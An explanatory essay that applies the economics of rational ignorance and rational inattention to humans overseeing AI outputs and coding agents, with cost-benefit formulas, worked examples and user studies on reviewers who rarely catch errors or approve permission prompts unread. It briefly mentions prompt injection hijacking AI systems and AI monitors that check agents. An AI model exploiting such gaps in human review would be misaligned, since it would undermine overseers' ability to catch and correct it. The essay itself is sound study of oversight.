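# When it is rational for human overseers to stay ignorant of what AI systems do

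## What rational ignorance means and what overseers of AI systems can inspect

Rational ignorance means choosing to go without information because getting it would take more time, effort or money than it is worth to the person choosing. The idea comes from public choice theory, the branch of economics that treats voters, politicians and officials as people weighing what they stand to gain and lose. It was first used to explain why so many voters know little about the policies they vote on.

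People who oversee AI systems face the same choice, often many times a day. An overseer is a person or body with the authority to approve, correct or stop what an AI system does, and inspection means examining the system's output or action itself. Much of what overseers are responsible for goes uninspected because they don't have enough time. According to the formula in *Flow-by-Flow* (2026), thorough review is possible only while the number of outputs multiplied by the review time for each stays within the reviewers' total time, and hiring and training add reviewer time more slowly than AI can add outputs. The problem is worse with AI agents, which carry out a task in many steps, running commands and editing files. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) point out in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that agents generate these steps faster than users can meaningfully review them. Even so,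 74% of the 86 deployed systems in a study cited by *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) relied primarily on human evaluation.

### Downs's argument about voters

The classic statement of rational ignorance is Anthony Downs's book *An Economic Theory of Democracy* (1957). In an article published shortly before the book, *An Economic Theory of Political Action in a Democracy* (1957), Downs starts from the rule that any act is rational when its marginal return is larger than its marginal cost. For information, the cost is mostly time, since even free data take time to absorb that the reader could have spent on something else. Downs makes an exception for what people pick up without trying, from small talk or the car radio, and asks whether a voter should seek out more.

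Studying politics improves the outcome for a voter only if it changes their vote from the wrong party to the right one and that vote decides the election. In *What is the probability your vote will make a difference?*, Gelman, Silver and Edlin (2009) estimated from state polls that an average American voter had a 1 in 60 million chance of deciding the 2008 presidential election. Suppose the better candidate would be worth $600 to a voter, and a weekend of study would turn a wrong vote into a right one. The expected gain from the weekend is $600 divided by 60 million, or a thousandth of a cent. If the stake were $600,000, the gain would still be only one cent. In the four states where a vote counted most, the estimated chance was about 1 in 10 million, which would raise the gain at the larger stake to only six cents.

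Downs thought it could be rational for some citizens to become informed, because they enjoy knowing about politics, expect a very close result, want to sway other people's votes, or need the facts to lobby. Everyone else has little reason to do so, because the benefit of a well-informed electorate is indivisible. Each citizen receives it whether or not he has done any reading, and no citizen can produce it alone. His own vote is "lost in a sea of other votes" (Downs's book, quoted by the blogger DBx, 2017).

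The negligible vote, one part of Downs's argument, is not a problem for a lone overseer, because a user who refuses to let an agent delete a folder stops the deletion. Inspection looks unrewarding to that user because the deletion may have been fine anyway. The problem of the negligible vote returns when several reviewers share the job.

### Why ignorance needs a reason

Cost does a great deal of work in Downs's argument, and a theorem in decision theory shows how much. In 1967 the British statistician I. J. Good proved that a person who maximises expected utility never lowers that expected utility by taking free information before deciding. Torsell (2024), in *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence*, sets out the proof and traces forerunners of it to an unpublished note by Frank Ramsey, a 1931 paper by the Polish logician Janina Hosiasson and a 1954 book by Leonard Savage. With A for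 the available acts and E for the possible results of looking, the theorem can be written as

Σₖ P(Eₖ) · maxⱼ EU(Aⱼ | Eₖ) ≥ maxⱼ Σₖ P(Eₖ) · EU(Aⱼ | Eₖ)

The left side is the expected utility of looking first and then choosing the best act given the result. The right side is the expected utility of choosing one act now for all cases. The left side cannot be smaller, because a person who has looked can still take the act she would have chosen without looking. The two sides are equal only when one act is best whatever the result.

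Suppose a reviewer can publish or discard a notice drafted by an AI system. Publishing a correct notice is worth $10, publishing a wrong one costs $100, and discarding a notice is worth nothing. If 5% of notices are wrong, publishing them unread yields an average of 0.95 × $10 − 0.05 × $100, or $4.50. With a free and infallible check, she publishes only the correct ones and averages $9.50. The check is therefore worth $5, which is the 5% chance of an error times the $100 saved by catching it. If wrong notices did no harm, the check would be worth nothing because she would publish everything anyway.

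The theorem applies only if the person uses the information rationally once she has it, and if which answer is true does not itself change what her options are worth. *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem* gives cases in which free information can do harm even when both conditions hold. In one, a reader wants a crime novel for its suspense and can find out beforehand who the villain is. Her pleasure does not depend on which character did it, but knowing would spoil the book.

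In another case, a reliable predictor has filled two boxes according to whether she expected the chooser to look out of the window. If she expected him to look, the black box holds $1 and the white box nothing; if not, the white box holds $2 and the black box nothing. The chooser thinks the two equally likely. Without looking, he takes the white box, for an expected $1. If he looks, he will infer that she foresaw it and take the black box. The expected value of that plan is only 50 cents, since looking cannot change what is already in the boxes. This case violates a different condition, that the chance of each possible finding must not depend on whether he looks. Looking makes it certain that he will find he has looked, and that finding changes which box he takes. In ordinary life, the other party is more often a supplier or an employee who behaves differently when expecting an inspection.

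Wheeler reports that Bayesians, theorists who treat belief as probability, usually reply that such cases are not exceptions, because learning in them has a hidden cost. Either way, someone who declines to look needs a reason, which will be a cost, an effect on how someone else behaves, or a wish not to know.

### Four quantities

For an overseer the calculation needs four quantities.

| Symbol | Name | Meaning |
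|---|---|---|
| p | Error rate | The probability that a given output or action is wrong or harmful |
| d | Detection rate | The probability that an inspection finds an error that is there |
| L | Stakes | The loss avoided when an error is caught in time |
| c | Inspection cost | The time, money and forgone work that one inspection takes |

An inspection is worth p × d × L on average, before subtracting its cost, c. In the notices example, p was 5%, d was 1, L was $100 and c was zero. When c is positive, an inspection is worthwhile if p is above c / (d × L), which is called the inspection threshold.

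### Four ways of not looking

An uninspected output does not show why the overseer left it uninspected. In *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 experienced developers about how they supervise coding agents. One lets the agent "run wild" when building a demonstration whose design does not matter. Another reads and approves every line of code that will join a larger system, because colleagues will rely on him to know what it does. Leaving the demonstration unread is rational ignorance, because L is small there and the practice changes when L is large.

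Rational inattention means choosing what to attend to, and how closely, when attention takes time and effort. In the model in *Queue & AI* (2026), an experienced reviewer glances at each AI draft, forms a view of its risk, and then decides how long to check it while other tasks wait. The reviewer becomes more selective as the queue grows. *Counting the Bandages* (2026) tested how checking responds to risk, using an AI model as the reviewer and telling it the true error rate of the drafts. The model checked more when the error rate was higher, but the change was abrupt. In 96% of reviews it made either no lookups or all nine that a full check needed, and it switched from none to nine somewhere between error rates of 2% and 5%. Because the reviewer was an AI model, the experiment gives no direct evidence about people.

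Automation bias is a tendency to accept a system's suggestions even when they are wrong, as when a clerk has the correct figure on the desk but enters the system's figure instead. Unlike rational ignorance, it need not involve weighing whether checking is worth the effort. Real cases are harder to classify. One developer in the interviews had to judge an agent's use of a library he did not know, and said he usually has to trust the model in such cases. Dhanorkar and colleagues count this as a sign of automation bias, but learning a library takes time, which may not be worth it for a minor feature. It would help to know whether he checked more carefully when more was at stake.

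Deliberate ignorance means avoiding easily obtained information because it would be unwelcome or would create duties. For example, a manager is deliberately ignorant if she leaves an incident log unopened because she knows that an entry in it would oblige her to report, and she would still leave it unopened if it were quicker to read.

### Three kinds of overseer

The user of an AI agent is its closest overseer. Many agents show a permission prompt, which asks for the user's approval before an action such as running a command. The user can inspect the command and usually also the agent's plan, its log of steps, its stated reasoning, the changed files and the test results. Glancing at a prompt takes seconds, but dozens or hundreds of prompts arrive in a day, and reading the code properly takes far longer and has to be repeated after each revision. The developers whom Dhanorkar and colleagues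 interviewed rarely watched an agent at work and mostly reviewed its results afterwards. This may have been sensible, since they were giving their agents fairly small tasks in mid-2025. Long logs are also hard to use. In user studies reported in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026), participants who had a detailed record of an agent's steps missed small errors with large effects.

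*Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that users of Claude Code, the company's coding agent, approve 97% of permission prompts but reject 39% of the plans the agent submits. Anthropic also had 1,053 paid testers work through a coding session in which one prompt showed a clearly dangerous command. They refused it 13.6% of the time, and only about 5% of the time after 50 or more earlier prompts. These refusal rates count testers who clicked through without reading as well as those who read the command and missed the danger, so d, which concerns only prompts that somebody inspects, may be higher. The rates may also understate how often people refuse such commands on their own machines, because the testers were in a test environment with no project of their own to lose, which put L close to zero. Anthropic was also making a case for replacing most prompts with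 its own AI monitor, an AI system that checks another's actions, which blocked 89% of the same commands. The monitor has been the default in new Claude Code sessions on most individual and team plans since August 2026.

Paid reviewers see a finished report, spreadsheet or answer and its source material, but usually nothing of the model that made it. Some of them rate or label outputs for training, where an error they miss can pass into the next model. In *GDPval* (2025), OpenAI's test of AI models on tasks from 44 occupations, an expert took an average of 109 minutes to assess one AI deliverable, at a cost of $86, compared with 404 minutes and $361 to do the task from scratch. A reviewer working 40 hours a week could therefore assess about 22 deliverables. If the system produces 200 a week, the reviewer must either leave almost nine in ten unread or read them all much less thoroughly. The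 $86 is probably too low, because it is based on median wages and the experts were highly experienced.

Outside bodies such as regulators, auditors and legislatures often inspect less than any other overseer at present, though in principle they could inspect the most. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) report in *Frontier AI Auditing* that most third-party assessments rely on public information and publicly accessible products. They want auditors to examine the model's internals, the training process, how computing power is allocated and the records of company decisions, and to interview staff. They define four levels of assurance. At the highest, an auditor could rule out material deception by the company, but the upper two levels are not yet feasible.

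The law can give overseers some of this access. According to the European Commission's summary of *Article 92* of the EU's AI Act, general-purpose models can be evaluated through programming interfaces or source code. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* explains that the AI Office, the Commission's enforcement body, can do this when a company's answers to its information requests are insufficient, and that companies that refuse access face fines. Draft procedural rules would extend inspection to model weights (the numbers that training produces) and hosting infrastructure, according to MLex's *AI developers see how EU Commission could access their models*. For such a body, c includes scarce experts, secure premises and legal procedure. It also recurs, because an audit's conclusions can become misleading within days or weeks as the system changes, as Brundage and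 colleagues warn. Legislators are even further removed, since they write rules for systems they know mainly from reports and testimony.

### Whose benefit counts

L can stand for the overseer's own loss or for everyone's, and the choice can change whether looking is worthwhile. The voter's case shows how large the difference can be. In the letter *A new argument for estimating the probability* (2024), the philosopher Toby Ord argues that in an election that is not a foregone conclusion, the chance of casting the deciding vote cannot be much lower than one divided by the number of voters. The total benefit of a better result grows with the number of people who share it, which roughly offsets the smaller chance of deciding a larger election. If the better candidate is worth $600 to each of 300 million Americans, a vote with a 1 in 60 million chance of deciding the election has an expected value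 of $3,000 to the country. The weekend of study that gained the voter a thousandth of a cent is therefore well worthwhile when L includes everyone's loss.

The same split can occur at a permission prompt. Suppose that reading a command carefully takes ten seconds of the user's time, worth 10 cents, that one command in 10,000 is harmful, and that a careful reading catches half of those. If a harmful command would cost the user $200 in lost work, reading is worth one cent to the user. If it would also expose customers' records and cost the customers $20,000, reading is worth just over a dollar to the user and customers combined. Approving the command unread then saves the user a net nine cents but costs the user and customers together about 90 cents.

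## When checking one output is worth its cost

The inspection threshold, c / (d × L), follows from what a check can change. Suppose a reviewer will approve an output unless she finds something wrong with it. Looking changes the outcome only if the output is wrong and she notices the error, which happens with probability p × d and saves L. She should therefore inspect when

p × d × L > c

Dividing both sides by d × L gives the threshold.

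### A worked example

A check that costs $10 per output, catches 60% of errors and saves $2,000 for each error caught is worth its cost only if the error rate is above $10 / (0.6 × $2,000), or about 0.83%. If 2% of outputs are wrong, a batch of 1,000 contains 20 errors. Checking the whole batch costs $10,000, catches 12 errors and saves $24,000. If only 0.5% are wrong, the same $10,000 catches three errors and saves $6,000. The reviewer then does better to approve the batch unread, even though five errors get through instead of two.

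The threshold changes a lot with the stakes and the cost of checking. If an agent renames files in a folder that has a backup, a mistake costs only the time to restore them, say $50. A $10 check is then worthwhile only if about a third of such actions go wrong. A review that takes hours is also worthwhile only when the error rate is high. At the wages behind OpenAI's GDPval figures, a little under four hours of an expert's time costs $180, which puts the threshold at 15%.

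| Case | c | d | L | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short check, costly error | $10 | 0.6 | $2,000 | 0.83% |
| Action the user can undo | $10 | 0.6 | $50 | 33% |
| Review that takes hours | $180 | 0.6 | $2,000 | 15% |

A longer review would probably catch more. If the $180 review caught 90% of errors, its threshold would fall to 10%.

L is the amount saved by catching an error, which is usually less than the damage the error would do. If a wrong output would do $2,000 of damage but takes $400 of work to fix, L is $1,600 and the threshold for the short check rises to about 1%. False alarms add to the cost of checking. A reviewer who wrongly holds up 2% of the correct outputs, at $50 each, adds about $1 to the cost of every check. The cost also rises when her day is full, because she could spend the ten minutes on a riskier output. The calculation assumes that p is known, which is a strong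 assumption when the overseer seldom checks outputs.

### How thorough a check should be

Reviewers can also choose how carefully to check. *Delegation and Verification under AI* (Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi, 2026) models a worker who can do a task by hand, delegate it to an AI system and use the result as it is, or delegate it and check the result with some degree of effort. If the worker finds an error, he redoes the task himself.

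The detection rate in this model rises with effort, but each extra bit of effort adds less than the one before. The cost of checking rises faster and faster, because obvious errors show up at a glance while hidden ones may require recalculating the answer or consulting an expert. Writing s for effort, the worker chooses s to make

p × L × d(s) − c(s)

as large as possible. The best level is the point where a little more effort would save exactly as much as it costs, or p × L × d′(s) = c′(s), where the primes stand for the rates at which detection and cost rise with effort. If even the first moment of checking costs more than it saves, the best level is zero.

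Suppose the short check can be made longer, and every ten minutes of checking catches 60% of the remaining errors. The share of errors caught after t minutes is then d(t) = 1 − 0.4^(t/10). Suppose also that t minutes cost 0.5t + 0.05t² dollars, so ten minutes still cost $10 and catch 60% of errors. With L at $2,000, the best length of check depends on the error rate as follows.

| Error rate | Best length of check | Share of errors caught |
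|---|---|---|
| 0.2% | No check | 0% |
| 0.5% | 2.4 minutes | 20% |
| 2% | 9.9 minutes | 59% |
| 10% | 21 minutes | 86% |

At an error rate of 2%, the tenth minute of checking saves $1.54 and costs $1.45, while the eleventh would save $1.40 and cost $1.55. At 0.5%, a ten-minute check isn't worth its cost, but a two- or three-minute check is. An inspection threshold therefore applies only to a particular check, and an output that doesn't justify a full review may still justify a glance. Below an error rate of about 0.27%, even a glance costs more than it saves.

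In the model of Huang and colleagues, L also depends on the person checking. It equals the value of getting the task right times the probability that the worker's own attempt succeeds, minus the cost of that attempt. A worker who could not do the task well, or could do it only very slowly, gains little by discovering that the AI system did it badly.

Detection rates in real work can be far below 60%. To show how records of real work could supply the model's numbers, Huang and colleagues used data on one clinician who read 38 chest X-ray cases. The clinician got all 14 possible findings right in 44.7% of cases when working alone and in 39.5% with an AI system's help. The AI system alone did so in 36.8%. Its help cut the clinician's time per case by about a third. From these figures, Huang and colleagues infer that the clinician caught only about 9% of the system's errors, despite spending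 about 90% of the longest checking time in the data. At that detection rate, the threshold for the $10 check would be 5.4% instead of 0.83%. The true detection rate may be higher, because the model assumes that the clinician never replaced a correct AI reading with a wrong one. Huang and colleagues present the exercise as an illustration, not a test, of the model.

### Why small differences in skill can matter so much

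Two reviewers with the same information about an AI system and almost the same skill can rationally make opposite decisions about whether to check its outputs. Suppose that 1% of outputs are wrong, that each error costs $2,000, and that the only available check costs $10. A reviewer who catches 51% of errors prevents $10.20 in losses per check on average, so she checks everything. A colleague who catches 49% prevents only $9.80, so he checks nothing. Out of every 1,000 outputs, she lets through about five errors and he lets through all ten.

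The change is less sudden when reviewers can adjust their effort. In the model of Huang and colleagues, a worker who has already passed a task to an AI system checks less and less as his skill at finding errors declines, until he stops altogether. His effort can fall steeply. With the paper's illustrative settings, one such worker puts in nearly a quarter of full effort at a skill score of 0.2 and none below about 0.17. The stop becomes sudden again if every check requires a fixed amount of preparation, such as finding the right files and working out what the task was, because a very short check is then never worthwhile. The AI reviewer in *Counting the Bandages* behaved rather like this, usually checking either nothing or everything.

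The model produces a true jump between doing the work by hand and delegating it. For a given level of checking, the worker's payoff rises or falls in a straight line with the share of tasks he delegates, so if delegating one task raises his payoff, delegating all of them raises it most. In the paper's illustrations, the AI system gets 65% of tasks right and the worker 75%. A worker who is fairly quick at the task switches from doing every task by hand to delegating every task at a checking skill of about 0.35. Just above that level, he checks with about three-quarters of full effort and catches about a third of the system's errors.

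This jump depends on the linear relationship. When Huang and colleagues add a cost that grows faster than the share of work delegated, some workers delegate only part of their tasks, and the change becomes gradual. The worker's best choice may not suit the employer, who may lose more from an error.

### Where attention goes

So far the reviewer has chosen only whether to look and for how long. The theory of rational inattention, which the economist Christopher Sims set out in 2003, adds the choice of what to look at. *Rational Inattention* (Maćkowiak, Matějka and Wiederholt, 2021) explains that the theory treats information as freely available but assumes that it takes effort to absorb. Even a person with access to the whole internet therefore has to decide which questions to ask.

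The usual version of the theory measures information by how much it reduces uncertainty, using the quantity that information theorists call entropy. According to Matějka and McKay (2015), in *Rational Inattention to Discrete Choices*, this amounts to charging a fixed price for each yes-or-no question that the person needs to ask on average. They work out how someone facing that price would choose among a set of options. For a reviewer who can only approve or reject, their result is

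P(approve) = A · e^(v/λ) / (A · e^(v/λ) + 1 − A)

Here v is how much better it is to approve this output than to reject it, so v is negative for a bad output. λ measures how hard it is to get information. A is the share of all outputs that she approves, which depends on what she expects before she looks. When λ is large, v/λ is close to zero whatever the output is like, so the probability that she approves it stays close to A.

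Suppose that approving a good output is worth $100 more than rejecting it, approving a bad one is worth $300 less than rejecting it, and λ is $100. If 34% of outputs are bad, the reviewer does best by approving about half of all outputs and only 5% of the bad ones. If 6% are bad, she does best by approving 95% of all outputs and about half of the bad ones. Each bad output does the same harm in both cases, but she approves more of them in the second because she starts out expecting a good output, and it isn't worth paying for enough information to change her mind. If fewer than about 3% are bad, she should approve everything without looking.

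She also stops looking if more than about 64% of outputs are bad, and rejects everything. Looking is worthwhile only in between, where what she learns could change her decision. Maćkowiak and colleagues describe the same pattern in an employer deciding whether to hire an applicant. If the applicant's background makes success or failure likely enough, the employer decides from the background alone. Otherwise the employer gives the applicant some attention, and rarely turns away an excellent one or hires a terrible one, but often misjudges those near the borderline, where mistakes do the least harm.

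The same reasoning applies to the details of a single output. Matějka and McKay prove that a reviewer following the best strategy never spends effort distinguishing between two findings that lead to the same action. A reviewer deciding whether to let an agent delete a folder needs to know whether anyone still uses the files, but she has no reason to find out how old they are unless their age helps to show whether they are in use. Matějka and McKay also show that doubling everything at stake has the same effect on her choices as halving the effort needed to get each unit of information.

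The theory describes some kinds of oversight better than others. Maćkowiak and colleagues expect it to work best for decisions that people make repeatedly and with plenty of information available, because experience teaches them where to look. A personnel manager who reads hundreds of CVs a day knows which lines matter, but a driver has no such practice when the car in front bursts a tyre and spins out of control. A user who has approved hundreds of routine commands may be just as unprepared for an unusual one. Under the theory, wrong expectations do extra harm because they distort what a person looks at as well as what she concludes.

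If cost is measured by entropy, a more predictable answer costs less to learn, so confirming that a nearly always correct system was right again would cost very little. But reading 500 lines of code takes about as long whether an error is likely or not. Maćkowiak and colleagues accept that the measure doesn't fit every case, and give Sims's example of a prospector who can find out whether there is oil underground only by drilling a test well. When a reviewer has to read the whole output to learn anything, the fixed cost c describes inspection better.

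### How people's checking compares with the rule

*Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues, 2022) reports an early test. In five online studies, 731 participants had to say which of four exits led out of a maze, with suggestions from a simulated AI system that was usually right. Some saw only the suggested exit. Others also saw the suggested route highlighted on the maze. If the suggestion was wrong, the route ran through a wall. The researchers measured over-reliance, the share of wrong suggestions that participants accepted.

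Highlighting the route reduced over-reliance in the largest mazes, where tracing a path by eye takes a long time. It made no clear difference in small mazes, which people could easily solve themselves. Spelling the route out in words ("left, up, right") worked less well than highlighting it, presumably because following the words took more effort. When the route turned blue after passing through a wall, over-reliance fell to zero, though only 15 people saw that version. Over-reliance was also lower when a correct answer earned a bonus of $0.50 instead of $0.01. Easier checks and higher stakes both reduced over-reliance, as the inspection threshold implies.

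Vasconcelos and colleagues had expected highlighting to help in medium-sized mazes too, but found no clear effect. They suggest that those mazes were not hard enough for highlighting to save much work. Money also doesn't explain everything participants did. At the one-cent bonus, even a perfect check was worth at most a quarter of a cent, less than a second's pay at the study's basic rate. Participants in the first three studies received no bonus, yet many still corrected the AI system when its errors were easy to see. They may have wanted to do the job properly or protect their standing on the recruitment platform. L has to include such motives for the rule to describe real people.

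In *Looks Fine to Me*, a study of people working with AI agents, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) first interviewed 12 regular users of generative AI. The users said they checked less when the stakes were low, when they were short of time or when they trusted the system. One said, "Once I know it is doing a good job, then I become mindless." Some had decided not to check, but others realised only afterwards that they had accepted something without thinking about it.

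In the laboratory, 36 people with at least basic Python skills each completed six programming tasks with a coding agent. In two of the tasks, the agent's code contained an error that the automatic tests did not catch. The researchers had warned participants that passing the tests did not guarantee correct code. Participants fixed the hidden error in 28 of 71 cases, a detection rate of 39%. At that rate, the threshold for the $10 check would be about 1.3%. The detection rate was 17% among the six beginners and 57% among the seven advanced programmers, which would give thresholds of about 3% and 0.9%. On these figures, beginners have less reason to check than advanced programmers do, and their checks give less assurance that the code is correct.

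In 34 of the 43 cases where participants missed the error, they rated their confidence at four or five out of five. They were nearly as confident when they missed an error as when they fixed one, so their confidence was a poor guide to when to stop checking. They spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they fixed the error and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they missed it, although they probably spent some of the extra time on the repair itself.

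Lack of effort explains only some of the misses. In 65 of the 71 cases, participants did something beyond running the automatic tests, but in 23 of these they made only a general check, such as running the supplied example again. In one task, the agent's code for a billing system ignored refunds. Running the example again might not reveal that, but entering a charge and an equal refund would, because the balance should be zero. In five cases, participants produced a result that exposed the error but did not notice the error. In the second half of the session, after seeing how their first three solutions had done, they fixed 51% of the hidden errors, up from 28%. They made extra checks about as often as before, but they chose the checks better and understood the results better. The value of d can therefore vary widely for the same c.

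Participants also seemed to change their minds about the agent too quickly. They fixed a hidden error in 12 of 24 cases when it came straight after a task the agent had visibly failed, but in 1 of 11 when one correct task came in between. One success is weak evidence that an agent that just failed is now reliable, so participants should not have reduced their checking so much. The 1 of 11 figure comes from only six people, and Dissanayake and colleagues treat the result as suggestive.

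These were short laboratory exercises, and one participant said they felt too unimportant to deserve much effort. Developers describe similar considerations in their real work. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed another 115 about permission prompts from agents. How closely the practitioners examined these prompts depended on the importance of the task, the consequences of the action, their trust in the agent and the time they had. They were more comfortable granting limited, low-risk access than access to sensitive data or permission for destructive actions.

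Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) surveyed 203 users of coding agents for *From Delegation to Action Approval*, asking how carefully they reviewed an agent's code and how often they approved its actions without close review. Of the 105 who carefully reviewed most or all of the code, 61% often approved at least one type of action without looking closely, compared with 67% of everyone else. The difference was too small to rule out chance.

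A developer can follow the rule and still treat code and actions differently, because code stays in the product and other people build on it, while many commands are routine and easy to reverse. The answers also varied somewhat with risk. About 21% of respondents often let agents read passwords and other sensitive files without close review, while 36% often let them connect to the internet or outside tools that way. Half said they sometimes approved code they didn't fully understand because rewriting it would take too long. That fits the model of Huang and colleagues, in which overseers have less reason to look for an error that takes more effort to correct.

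The answers from developers with the most at stake are harder to explain. Sixty-five respondents worked on systems whose failure could cause physical, medical or operational harm. A higher L lowers the threshold, so they should have looked more closely than other respondents, but for six of the seven types of action, they reported more often approving without close review. Of the developers who knew of a security or privacy problem involving agents, 70% often approved some type of action without close review, compared with 43% of those who knew of none. This difference remained after Wu and colleagues adjusted for how often and how long respondents had used agents. The adjustment matters because heavy users might both hear about more problems and approve more actions.

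Some of these developers may have had protection that the survey missed, since it relied on self-reports and did not cover safeguards such as lists of pre-approved commands. The harm might also fall mainly on people other than the developer. But respondents who gave their agents more independence were no more likely to use the safeguards that the survey did cover, such as restricting what an agent could access.

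How much independence developers give AI agents seems to depend a good deal on personal habit. Wu and colleagues compared this across 11 kinds of work, from planning to testing, and found that differences between developers accounted for 28% of the variation and differences between kinds of work for only 2%. The other 70% was unexplained, and the kind of work is only a rough guide to the stakes, since a developer may be testing a hobby project or a hospital system. Even so, security work got only a little less independence than testing. For security and compliance, 39% of developers gave agents a high degree of independence, compared with 53% for testing.

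## What an overseer fails to learn by not looking

An overseer must know the error rate to use the inspection threshold, but one who never inspects has no sound way to learn it. In the earlier example, a $10 check catches 60% of errors and saves $2,000 for each one caught, so it is worth running only if the error rate is above 0.83%. An overseer who has read none of the outputs cannot tell whether the error rate is above or below that threshold.

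### Ignorance that nobody chose

Critics of rational ignorance raised a similar objection about voters. Bennett and Friedman (2008), in *The Irrelevance of Economic Theory to Understanding Economic Ignorance*, argue that the public's ignorance of economics is neither rational nor irrational, because nobody chose it. Caplan (2008), in *Reply to My Critics*, quotes their main point that people could judge whether a search was worthwhile only if they already knew what there was to find and what it was worth. People who don't know that there is anything to find are radically ignorant. Evans and Friedman (2011), in *“Search” Vs. “Browse”*, use this idea to explain how people make mistakes without being irrational. They contrast searching, where people can work out the value of the information in advance, with browsing.

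A manager may know that an AI system sometimes gets invoice totals wrong and decide that checking them isn't worth her time. But if it has never occurred to her that the system might pay the same invoice twice, she hasn't decided whether to check for duplicate payments.

In *Rational Ignorance Can’t Explain Voter Behavior* (Cato Unbound, 2013), Jeffrey Friedman points out that 70% of voters say their own vote is "really important", so they can hardly have neglected politics because they think their vote doesn't matter. He thinks they stop learning because they believe they already know enough.

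Caplan replies that people need very little knowledge to judge whether more is worth having. Almost everyone deletes spam unread, although an offer of millions might be genuine. The law professor Ilya Somin adds, in Cato Unbound's *Why (Most) Political Ignorance is Rational and Why it Matters* (2013), that people sensibly settle for less knowledge when a mistake would do them little harm. He was happy to call *The Hunger Games* probably the best film of 2012 without seeing most of its competitors, but would have studied the question if he alone had been choosing the Oscar winner.

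A rough estimate is enough when the error rate is far from the threshold. An overseer whose agent renames backed-up files needs to know only that it gets fewer than a third of them wrong. When the threshold is 0.83%, a rough estimate may not show whether the error rate is above or below it. People have good grounds for their view of spam because they have seen plenty of it and heard about the frauds, but an overseer may have no comparable evidence about a new AI system.

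The two kinds of ignorance may need different remedies. Somin thinks a warning would do much to cure ignorance people have not chosen, but little to cure ignorance that suits their incentives. Some of his opponents think rewards cannot help people who do not know what they are missing. Gibbons, in *Political Ignorance is Both Rational and Radical*, argues that both kinds exist, and that the complexity of the information matters more than the kind of ignorance. A bonus for each error found might persuade the manager to check more totals. It might also lead her to look for other kinds of error, but telling her about duplicate payments would be quicker.

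### When nothing seems to go wrong

An overseer who doesn't check outputs can mistake undetected errors for successes. Suppose he starts out thinking that 5% of outputs are wrong, as confidently as if he had seen 20 outputs and found one error. He then approves 100 outputs unread and hears of no problems. If he counts all 100 as correct, he now has one error in 120 cases, and his estimate falls to 0.83%. His estimate has reached the threshold even though he read none of the 100 outputs.

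How much an overseer should learn from hearing of no errors depends on how often errors come to light without his looking. If he starts with an estimated error rate of 5% and one in ten errors comes to light this way, 100 cases with no reported error should lower his estimate only to about 3.4%, and if no errors come to light this way, his estimate should stay at 5%.

People seem to fill gaps in feedback with what they expected. *What is coded into memory in the absence of outcome feedback?* reports three experiments in which participants learned the outcomes of only some cases. The results suggest that they remembered the other cases as having turned out the way they thought most likely. This need not do harm. Elwin, Juslin and colleagues (2007), in *Constructivist Coding*, found that people who learned from selective feedback performed no worse for it. But those participants had some feedback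 to correct their expectations, and an overseer who inspects nothing may have almost none.

An overseer may keep trusting an AI even after noticing its errors. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026), some participants had an assistant that made false claims, and they received no feedback on their own answers. They were harder to persuade than participants whose assistant made true claims, yet by the final trial they trusted their assistant just as much. They may have needed someone else to confirm the assistant's errors before they trusted it less.

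*Vibe Visualizing* (2026), a study of novices who made charts with ChatGPT, similarly found that several participants rarely checked a chart unless something looked wrong, even though they said they did not fully trust ChatGPT. The charts had an average of 2.4 design flaws, but participants rated their satisfaction at 3.9 out of 5.

Organisations can also mistake luck for safety. Willison (2025), in *The Normalization of Deviance in AI*, discusses an essay by Johann Rehberger that takes its title phrase from Diane Vaughan. An organisation that relaxes its safety rules without an accident may come to treat the relaxed rules as normal, which is part of the usual explanation for the loss of the space shuttle Challenger. Willison is concerned about prompt injection, in which instructions in text that an AI system reads hijack the system. He wonders whether anyone will care about the risk before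 it causes an expensive, well-publicised failure.

### What a random sample can show

An overseer can estimate the error rate by inspecting a random sample of outputs. This can be worthwhile even when a single check is not. Suppose he thinks there is an 80% chance that 0.2% of outputs are wrong and a 20% chance that 3% are. The average is 0.76%, so one check saves an average of $9.12 and costs $10. But if 10,000 outputs are still to come and the rate is 3%, checking them all would save $260,000 more than it costs. Because he puts the chance of the higher rate at 20%, learning the rate is worth up to $52,000. A sample of 200 costs $2,000 and, at a 3% error rate, has a 97% chance of revealing at least one error.

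The same reasoning shows how much a clean sample proves. Each check finds an error with probability p × d, so the probability of finding none in n checks is (1 − p × d)ⁿ. This falls to 5% when p is approximately

p = 3 / (n × d)

Statisticians call this value the 95% upper bound. If the error rate were any higher, a clean run of that length would happen less than 5% of the time. With d at 0.6 and c at $10, the bound falls as follows.

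| Checks with no errors found | Upper bound on p | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 5% | $1,000 |
| 300 | 1.7% | $3,000 |
| 600 | 0.83% | $6,000 |
| 3,000 | 0.17% | $30,000 |

It therefore takes about 600 clean checks, costing $6,000, to support the belief that the error rate is below the 0.83% threshold. Substituting c / (d × L) for p shows that n is always about 3L / c, so good evidence that checking isn't worthwhile costs n × c, or about 3L, which is three times what catching one error saves.

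The sample is cheap if thousands of decisions follow. Checking another 10,000 outputs would cost $100,000. If the true error rate is 0.2%, those checks would save only $24,000, so the overseer is $76,000 better off stopping after the sample. An overseer with only 500 outputs to approve would have fewer outputs than the sample requires.

An AI system is likely to pass only if its error rate is well below the threshold. At an error rate of 0.5%, the chance that the reviewer finds no errors in 600 checks is only 16%, and at 0.2% it is still only 49%. A system can still pass after the reviewer finds one error, because about 950 checks with a single error found support the same bound. The reviewer finds errors sooner in bad systems. At an error rate of 3%, the first is found after an average of 56 checks.

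The overseer can decide whether to keep using a check without knowing its detection rate. If the $10 check catches only 30% of errors, the error rate could still be as high as 1.7% after 600 clean checks, but the threshold for such a weak check is also 1.7%. The clean checks don't show that the outputs are good, however. At a detection rate of 9%, which Huang and colleagues inferred for their clinician, up to 5.6% of outputs could be wrong after 600 clean checks, and a better check might be well worth paying for.

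### What a clean sample can miss

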